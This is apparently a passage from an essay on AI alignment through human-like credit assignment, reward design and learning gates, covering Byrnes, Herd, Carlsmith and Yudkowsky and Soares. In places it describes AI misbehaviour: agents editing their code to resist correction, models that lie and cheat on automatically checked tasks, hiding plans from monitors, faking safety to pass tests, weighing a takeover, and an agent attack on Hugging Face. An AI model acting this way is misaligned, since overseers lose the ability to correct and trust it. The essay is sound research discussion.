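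The May 2026 version of Byrnes's paper is still a preprint with "a sketch" in its title. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* takes up his account and argues that AI research has neglected the question of what should drive learning. It was written by a researcher who proposed in 2016 that the brain probably has many specialised training signals, and it supports the research programme more than the compassion circuit.

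Others doubt that compassion needs a special mechanism. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that feeling other people's emotions as one's own comes from the ordinary design of the mammalian brain, and that evolution could then build on it. The thought of a friend's happiness resembles the thought of one's own, so a learned value for one would carry over to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the two situations aren't very similar and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things. With enough experience, a learner would learn that someone else's meal doesn't relieve its own hunger. If he is right, designers can't expect compassion to appear in an AI just because it learns as the brain does.

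In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that automatic empathy comes from associative learning, through experiences such as feeling the same emotion as someone else at the same time. She argues that new experience can strengthen it and social change can break it. This fits Byrnes's gate, which would allow learning in company, because new experiences with people would still update the response. If long periods alone were enough to weaken compassion, that would count against Byrnes, since the gate should be closed then.

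### When learning stops too soon

The simplest way to limit over-sculpting is *early stopping*, which means switching off all updates to the agent's desires after a set time. This often works in ordinary machine learning, because a model learns the broad pattern in its data before it memorises the noise. Some alignment researchers have hoped that an agent would likewise learn what its designers want before it learns the loopholes.

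Byrnes is sceptical of stopping learning early because the desire designers want may not be the simpler one. An agent needs to understand what another person believes both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them. He thinks it would first learn to avoid getting caught, since people show annoyance when they notice a deception. Stopping early would then preserve a bad desire. He therefore looks to gates that block particular updates in particular situations.

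Making the reward non-behaviourist isn't enough either. Curiosity depends on what the agent already knows, so it is non-behaviourist by his definition, but he thinks it makes alignment harder. A reward for discovering something new doesn't depend on whether the discovery helps or harms anyone.

An agent might also prevent its own learning. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so that he wouldn't come to want them, much as Turner's imagined agent stays away from the blueberry. An advanced AI might edit its own code to stop its desires from changing. That would preserve good desires, but it would also be dangerous because designers couldn't correct bad ones. The result would also depend on which desires the agent acquired first, and therefore on the order of its training or even on chance. Byrnes considers this *path-dependence* a minor problem. With an over-sculpted agent, by comparison, designers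 can at least study the reward function to work out which strategies would score well.

He worries more about what happens to a fixed desire when the concepts behind it change. In 2023 he proposed finding the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, marking it as extremely desirable and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about the plan. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as an agent learns. Suppose the agent could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. Doing so would fit some of its associations with helping people and conflict with others, and future technology could produce much stranger cases.

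A person who isn't sure what to think of such a case can imagine it from several angles and notice how each one feels. Byrnes argues that this makes the concept of "human flourishing" seem more stable than it is, because people asking whether something counts as flourishing are partly asking whether it seems good to them. An AI that had the concept but lacked human social instincts couldn't check it this way. It might settle the question almost at random, or form new concepts that it doesn't care about.

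One commenter noted that an agent can have the "over" and "under" faults at once, although the words suggest a happy medium between them. For instance, it might have learned to exploit its overseers' approval while also holding an early, crude idea of what helping them means, and no single learning rate would fix both problems.

Another commenter thought designers should rely less on a perfect reward function and more on teaching an AI gradually, as parents raise a child. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks no environment could make up for a bad reward function. He adds that most learned responses don't last without continued reinforcement. For example, a mouse that has learned to expect cheese when it smells it soon stops expecting it if the cheese stops coming. On this view, a good upbringing would need something like a gate on learning to preserve its effects.

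### Human preferences as critic values

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's decision-making, is more hopeful about editing desires directly. He suggests that human preferences are largely the output of a critic, so a person's "values" are close to the estimates in a value function. In his view, people differ from other animals mainly because they can attach such estimates to almost any idea, even one as abstract as freedom.

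The evidence is strongest for simple predictions in animals. Dopamine cells respond to a signal that predicts food, and the response is roughly half as large if food follows only half the time. Monkeys' dopamine cells also respond to advance information about how much water is coming, even though the information doesn't change the amount. In people, brain scans show similar activity for money and social rewards. Herd acknowledges that nobody has direct data on how the dopamine system treats abstract ideas, so applying these findings to an idea like freedom is an extrapolation.

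If he is right, a separate critic would give developers a convenient place to adjust a future AI's goals. They could prompt the AI to think about human flourishing and then raise the value of whatever concepts were active. Herd doesn't claim this would solve alignment. Developers would still have to choose the right goal and identify the right concepts, and he worries that the values might shift later. The meaning of the chosen concept can also change while its value stays high, the same weakness that made Byrnes pessimistic about his own plan.

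A commenter pointed out that heroin would strongly excite the brain's reward circuits, yet most people don't want it. Copying only those circuits would therefore miss the part of what people value that depends on how their lives have gone. Herd answered that when people think through the consequences of taking heroin, the critic assigns a very low value to withdrawal and addiction. Separating the reward function from the learned value function resolves much of this disagreement. Heroin would score highly on the first, but a person who has never tried it can still give it a low value on the second, and most people are glad that reward hasn't trained them to want it.

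Herd also notes that the dopamine response depends on recent experience, which complicates any attempt to copy human values as a fixed set of numbers. Four food pellets cause a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in one that has recently had ten. He concludes that people aren't maximising any single quantity.

### How far this applies to language models

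Byrnes wrote mainly about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he thinks today's language models are basically fine. He attributes this to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate human text before any reinforcement learning. When developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, they limit how far it can depart from its pretrained behavior. Without that limit, the model may learn a strange way to score highly, such as repeating the word "bean", but this is more useless than dangerous. His argument would apply fully to a language model only if most of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

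In 2025 he was already more worried about training on tasks with automatic checks, where developers often use GRPO. Models trained this way had lied and cheated, and he expected the good influence of pretraining to weaken as developers did more of this training. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this worry, but METR didn't investigate the agents' training, so the attack doesn't confirm his explanation.

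Some commenters thought Byrnes underrated what models learn from text. One argued that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, and would rather have the world governed by something with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen person. Another guessed that Byrnes's judgements after a day's thought would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. Byrnes replied that future systems might not learn by imitation at all, and that competition would favour systems that were more determined and more willing to bend rules.

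A gate would also be harder to place in a language model. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to store beliefs and desires separately, but a language model stores both in the same weights. Developers could still set g to 0 for whole rollouts whose scores they distrust, or for selected weights, as in gradient routing. Either approach needs a way to identify when learning should stop. In Byrnes's account of compassion, a face or a voice provides an easily detected signal. A coding model would need a sign that its tests are sound that is equally easy to detect, but faulty tests often look just like good ones.

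The obvious way to give a language model a non-behaviourist reward is to score its written reasoning. This carries a different risk, because it could teach the model to hide its plans, as in the example of the concealed hack. One commenter suggested studying inoculation prompting as an approximate substitute, because it affects which motive a reward strengthens without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

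## Human-likeness as a route to predictable and safe agents

Gates, inoculation and MONA each address a particular way training can go wrong, while human-likeness might help more broadly. People understand one another partly by assuming that other minds work like their own, so an agent that learned from outcomes as people do might be easier to anticipate, teach and correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how people use their own brains as templates for understanding others in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that early humans needed to tell friends from people about to betray them, and that their best tool was a brain resembling everyone else's. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe winces, because imagining the pain produces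 a little of it. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn about stubbed toes from the outside. People trying to understand the AI likewise have to learn about it from the outside.

*An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* (2023) uses the term *gemini modeling* for understanding a goal or idea in someone else's mind through its twin in one's own. For example, two people have much the same concept of a coffee cup, so what one of them does with it makes sense to the other. This works only if the rest of the two minds is similar too, because what a goal leads to depends on everything else the mind knows and can do.

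### What each part of the argument needs

The argument combines several aims, and they call for different kinds of resemblance.

| Aim | What the agent would need |
|---|---|
| Anticipate it in familiar situations | Consistent behaviour, human-like or not |
| Anticipate it in new situations | A similar mechanism, or a constraint that holds whatever the mechanism |
| Teach it by reward and punishment | Human-like learning behaviour, especially in which actions it credits |
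| Correct it when it goes wrong | Values that lead it to accept correction |

In familiar situations, a long enough record of behaviour will do. People predict lifts and washing machines without having anything in common with them.

A mind's record is less useful once it starts applying its abilities in a new way. According to *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an observer can then follow the mind only if its abilities come from the same sources as the observer's own. This condition is hard to meet because nobody understands most of those sources explicitly. Human-like credit assignment would meet only a small part of it. After a soufflé collapses, an experienced cook may blame the oven and a beginner the recipe, even if both assign credit by the same rules, because they know different things about soufflés.

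The essay allows that law, negotiation and mathematical proof may be exceptions, since they may constrain behaviour regardless of what produces it. An observer might then expect an agent to keep a contract without knowing how the agent thinks.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests another way to predict what people will do, based on how their values fit together. People want many things because they expect those things to lead to others they want, so someone who knows a few of a person's values can work out more of them. A father who takes night shifts to pay for his daughter's schooling will probably give them up when she graduates. The same inference would work on an artificial agent whose values fit together in this way, whatever credit rule produced them.

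The case for human-like credit assignment is strongest when people teach the agent. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked participants to train learners such as a virtual dog that had to follow a path. People used rewards to tell the dog which steps were right, and their feedback often left a loophole for a learner that only collected reward. Suppose a teacher gives +1 whenever the dog returns to the path and −0.5 whenever it leaves. Each trip off the path and back earns a net 0.5, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent may keep leaving the path to earn the reward for returning. A person would understand that the teacher wants the dog to stay on the path. The argument is for an agent that responds to feedback as a person would, which it could do by any internal method.

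An agent can be perfectly predictable and still resist correction. People generally resist attempts to kill them or to change their values by force, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An agent that resembled people in this respect would be hard to switch off, even though it would be easy to understand.

Working like a human mind could also make an AI more dangerous. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that a human-like mind running on computers would be easy to scale up. Developers could enlarge it, copy its most productive habits of thought thousands of times and give each copy access to what the others knew. Its abilities might then grow very quickly. The other side of the dilemma is that if an AI doesn't work like a person, people will struggle to tell what it is trying to do. The essay accepts that real systems may fall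 somewhere between these two cases.

Designers can also make an agent predictable by making it simple. Under MONA, for example, someone who knows the overseer's standards knows much about what training will encourage, even though the agent learns less like a person.

### Agents trained to imitate human choices

Agents that behave like people already exist, mostly in games. Their designers trained them on records of human choices or with partners that imitated people. None of these experiments tests human-like credit assignment.

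*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks. Each learned from 12 million online games between players of similar strength, with ratings from about 1100 for the weakest group to 1900 for the strongest. Maia predicts the move a person would play rather than looking for the best move, and it doesn't search ahead. At best, it was right about 52% of the time. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions, depending on the player's level. No program could reach 100% by predicting a single move, because players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position.

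Maia shows that a machine can predict people, including many of their mistakes. But the predictability argument depends on people being able to predict the machine. They probably can if the program plays like a club player, but Maia's match rates don't measure this.

Imitation alone tends to produce weaker play than that of the best people it copies, since it also copies their blunders. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning. Their method for the board game Diplomacy, piKL, starts from τ(a), the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action a, and Q(a), the estimated value of that action. In its simplest form, the agent plays a with a probability proportional to

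τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The setting λ, unrelated to the λ used for eligibility traces, controls how closely the agent follows human play. Suppose people choose a safe move 90% of the time and a daring one 10%, and the agent values them at 0.5 and 0.7. The agent plays the daring move 12% of the time with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.1, and 86% with λ = 0.05. If the network gives a move zero probability, the agent never plays it, however good it is.

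In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and do well only if others cooperate with them. Jacob and colleagues' agent, which played a version without conversation, predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. A follow-up by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added reinforcement learning. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, its two agents came first and third in the ratings. The agents therefore stayed close to human play and still excelled in a game that depends on other people's expectations.

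Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. The agents that trained with copies did very well together, but their scores fell sharply with a human partner because they relied on habits that people don't share. In a study with 60 participants and five kitchen layouts, agents trained with the imitation model did better overall than those trained with copies.

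The agents that did better in Overcooked had learned what to expect from human-like partners, but were not especially human-like themselves. This supports giving agents experience with people, which is a different proposal from making them learn as people do.

More recent work has improved on these agents. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained a chess program, Allie, that also imitates how long people think and when they resign. It searches longer in positions where a person would think longer. Against online opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that Overcooked agents can learn to work with people without any human data. They trained agents with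 a single partner across a huge variety of automatically generated kitchens, and these agents worked better with people than those trained by competing methods. Training in varied environments may therefore replace some of what Carroll and colleagues obtained from human data.

The most ambitious attempt to imitate people's choices is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025). Binz and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment, including experiments on learning from reward. But it only predicts how a reward will change a person's next choice, and does not itself learn from the reward.

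Researchers could test predictability directly by showing people an agent's past actions and rewards, asking them to predict its next choice, and varying only the agent's credit-assignment rule. Nguyen and colleagues' navigation study measured how closely agents with different rules resembled people, but its participants did not have to predict an agent's choices.

### Must safe motives be human-like?

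Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs built by anything like current methods will have motives too strange to be safe. In Carlsmith's summary of their argument, training leaves an AI with a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour. Such an AI most wants a world that people would find worthless. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could take over and create that world, so they conclude that building one with current techniques would end in catastrophe.

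*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that agents' drives will be alien. It traces friendship and romantic love to particular needs of our ancestors, such as the need for allies in tribal conflicts. In its account, these feelings blurred into general kindness because evolution took shortcuts in brains that couldn't yet reason everything out. Just as a robot arm works without blood, a mind that developed differently could do the same work without these feelings.

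An obvious reply is that language models learn from human writing. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this makes human concepts more likely to affect what an AI wants, but they think it helps very little. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters. Asking for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, and correcting the spelling, would greatly improve the monkeys' odds, but they would still have almost no chance. The comparison illustrates their view but gives no way to estimate the odds for an AI. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

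Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe motives built from human concepts, whether or not any person has those motives. An AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would count as human-like if it understood "paperclip" as people do. Under this definition, he has some doubts about the first step of the argument. Evolution could not aim people directly at spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept, whereas a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean very early in its training. But he considers it quite plausible that future AIs will have alien motives, and most of his essay is about what would follow if they do.

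His main reply is that the argument assumes the wrong goal. If designers wanted an AI to reshape the whole future according to its own values, even slight errors in those values might be disastrous. He thinks they should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue. He expects this goal to leave more room for error in the AI's motives.

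One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI would judge some cases strangely. But two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and this doesn't mean that either will lie in any particular one. Carlsmith compares the AI's task to recognising cats in photographs. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they work well on most new pictures. They need a less exact concept of a cat than a program that has to produce the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an AI that uses honesty to rule out actions needs a less exact concept of honesty than one that tries to create as much honesty as possible.

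Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will be impossible to satisfy, so the AI will always have some use for more resources. Carlsmith answers that a reason to take over isn't always enough to make an AI do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI values a successful takeover at 2 and a failed one at −4, and has an even chance of success. The plan also requires lying, which the AI values at −3. The expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −4, so the AI refuses. If it were certain to succeed without lying, the expected value would be +2 and it would go ahead.

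That second case illustrates what Carlsmith regards as perhaps the main difficulty. An AI that pursues a long-term goal under a list of prohibitions may find a harmful route that none of them covers. This could happen even to an AI with human concepts, and stronger prohibitions alone don't solve it. An AI that treated lying as infinitely bad might do nothing useful, to avoid any risk of saying something false. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what AIs can do as well as shape their motivations.

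A commenter on the essay doubted that training could make such prohibitions deep enough. The commenter argued that people follow norms partly because their reward system makes them feel good about being decent, while AIs trained on outcomes would focus mainly on the outcome and treat the rules as superficial constraints. This objection is about credit assignment, since an agent rewarded only for finishing a task gets no credit for finishing it honestly unless the designers reward honesty separately.

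Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make an AI harder to predict, so his reply does not refute the predictability argument. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives, and hopes that less capable AIs will help people find a safer way to build the more capable ones. He published the essay in a personal capacity in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he does argue that AIs should approach philosophical questions in a human-like way.

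In 2025 Carlsmith could say that misbehaving AIs mostly had goals people would recognise, such as completing a task or surviving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mostly to have had such goals too, but they did serious harm. The attack also makes it harder to rely on his hope that future AIs will follow instructions about as well as the chatbots of 2025 did, and that this will be enough to get a great deal of useful work from them safely.

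### Human reward as a target

Designers could start from what rewards people instead of copying how people learn. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) considered whether an AI that serves people should try to give them what their reward functions favour. By his test, a measure of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for that person.

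Butlin uses "reward function" to mean an innate tendency to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. People have to learn to value other things, such as ice cream, books and particular friends. At first sight, a life high in reward seems good, with plenty to eat, close relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

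He also gives three reasons for pessimism. Reward signals arise inside the brain, so stimulating the brain directly might produce a life with high reward and nothing else. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, a life spent in a convincing simulation would also have high reward, although many philosophers think it would be a poor life. And people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that reinforcement learning describes well, in which case the AI would have no single function to use.

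The values a person develops depend on how they assign credit as well as on their reward function. Two people with the same reward function might enjoy a dinner equally, but one may credit the company and the other the wine. The first would then want to see the friend again, and the second would want another bottle. An agent given a correct human reward function could therefore develop quite different values from ours if it assigned credit differently.

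Byrnes's current research programme, like Butlin's question, begins with innate reward, but it would build something like that reward into the AI. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for a future brain-like AGI. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too, and if they can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. Nobody yet knows what code would produce those drives, which is why he has called for a field of reward function design. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that non-behaviourist rewards are rare in textbooks but central to human learning. The gate on compassion is one proposal within this programme.

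### Copying people's faults

People sometimes assign credit superstitiously. In a 1987 experiment, *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, the psychologist Koichi Ono gave students points at times unrelated to what they did. Some developed rituals anyway, and one kept jumping to touch the ceiling. An artificial agent with an eligibility trace, which credits recent actions when a reward arrives, could make the same mistake. Assigning credit based on what caused the reward would help correct this, and people do that too.

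Self-serving blame could be more harmful in an agent that people need to correct. Discounting a failure makes sense when something else caused it, as in the gold-mining game. But a coding agent that blamed all its failures on faulty tests would learn nothing from those failures, and would probably have plausible explanations for them. Its designers would want it to recognise faulty tests without becoming more suspicious of tests just because it had failed them.

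Short-sightedness is less clearly a fault for safety than for performance. The agents that best matched people in the hidden navigation grids discounted later rewards steeply, which made them perform worse. But Carlsmith points out that an AI with short-term goals has less reason to seek power, because the benefits would come too late to serve those goals. He thinks such AIs could be useful for jobs such as monitoring other systems. Designers who want short-sightedness for this reason can set it directly instead of copying the inconsistent human version.

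The natural answer to all these objections is to copy the strengths of human credit assignment and leave out its faults. This would make agents less predictable, though perhaps only slightly, since people can anticipate a colleague's excuses partly because they make similar ones themselves. But people have little trouble working with someone more careful or patient than they are, and an agent that assigned credit like an unusually fair-minded person might still be easy to understand.

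### Similar behaviour, different mechanism

Human-like behaviour can also give people false confidence, because the process behind it may be quite different from a person's. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that learning to predict many different people is a different task from being one of them. An AI can therefore learn to act like any of us on request without becoming much like a person.

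*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives the example of a hypothetical language model that aliens have trained on their own internet. The model might think like the aliens, or it might work much like our models and merely produce alien text. If it works like ours, then what a model writes is weak evidence about how it works.

A model can match people's choices across a wide range of experiments and still have a very different memory. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics found, for example, that Centaur could repeat back as many as 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Someone who relied on its match with people's choices to predict how it would handle a long list would be badly wrong.

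Carlsmith answers that people should judge human-likeness by the behaviour of the whole system, not by its inner workings. Safety depends on whether that behaviour becomes catastrophic in situations that actually arise, many of which developers can test beforehand. Testing works best if the agent isn't deliberately hiding how it would behave. An AI that was only pretending to be safe would pass the tests, and its resemblance to a trustworthy person would make the pretence more convincing.

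### Would human values survive great power?

An agent with human values might still be unsafe. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record gives little reassurance, and that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. *The Selfish Machine* discusses the view that selfishness and the desire for dominance come from natural selection. Optimists about AI conclude that a machine without that history need not have those vices. Designers who deliberately copy human drives give up some of this advantage, unless they copy very selectively.

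Carlsmith adds that if small errors in a sufficiently powerful AI's values would ruin the future, people should worry about one another for the same reason. Bob and Sally's slightly different ideas of honesty cause no trouble in daily life, but either might do terrible things with unlimited power. Current AI characters may come closer than many people to some human ideals of virtue. But AIs differ psychologically from people much more than people differ from one another, so the danger may be greater with AIs.

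Byrnes's argument that human-like AGIs could bring about a good future if people can is only partly reassuring, because people have achieved what they have while growing old, depending on one another and answering to courts and voters. Copying human social drives into an AGI would not reproduce these conditions. An AGI that could also duplicate itself and pool what every copy learned would be in a position no person has ever occupied, so past human behavior is limited evidence about what it would do.
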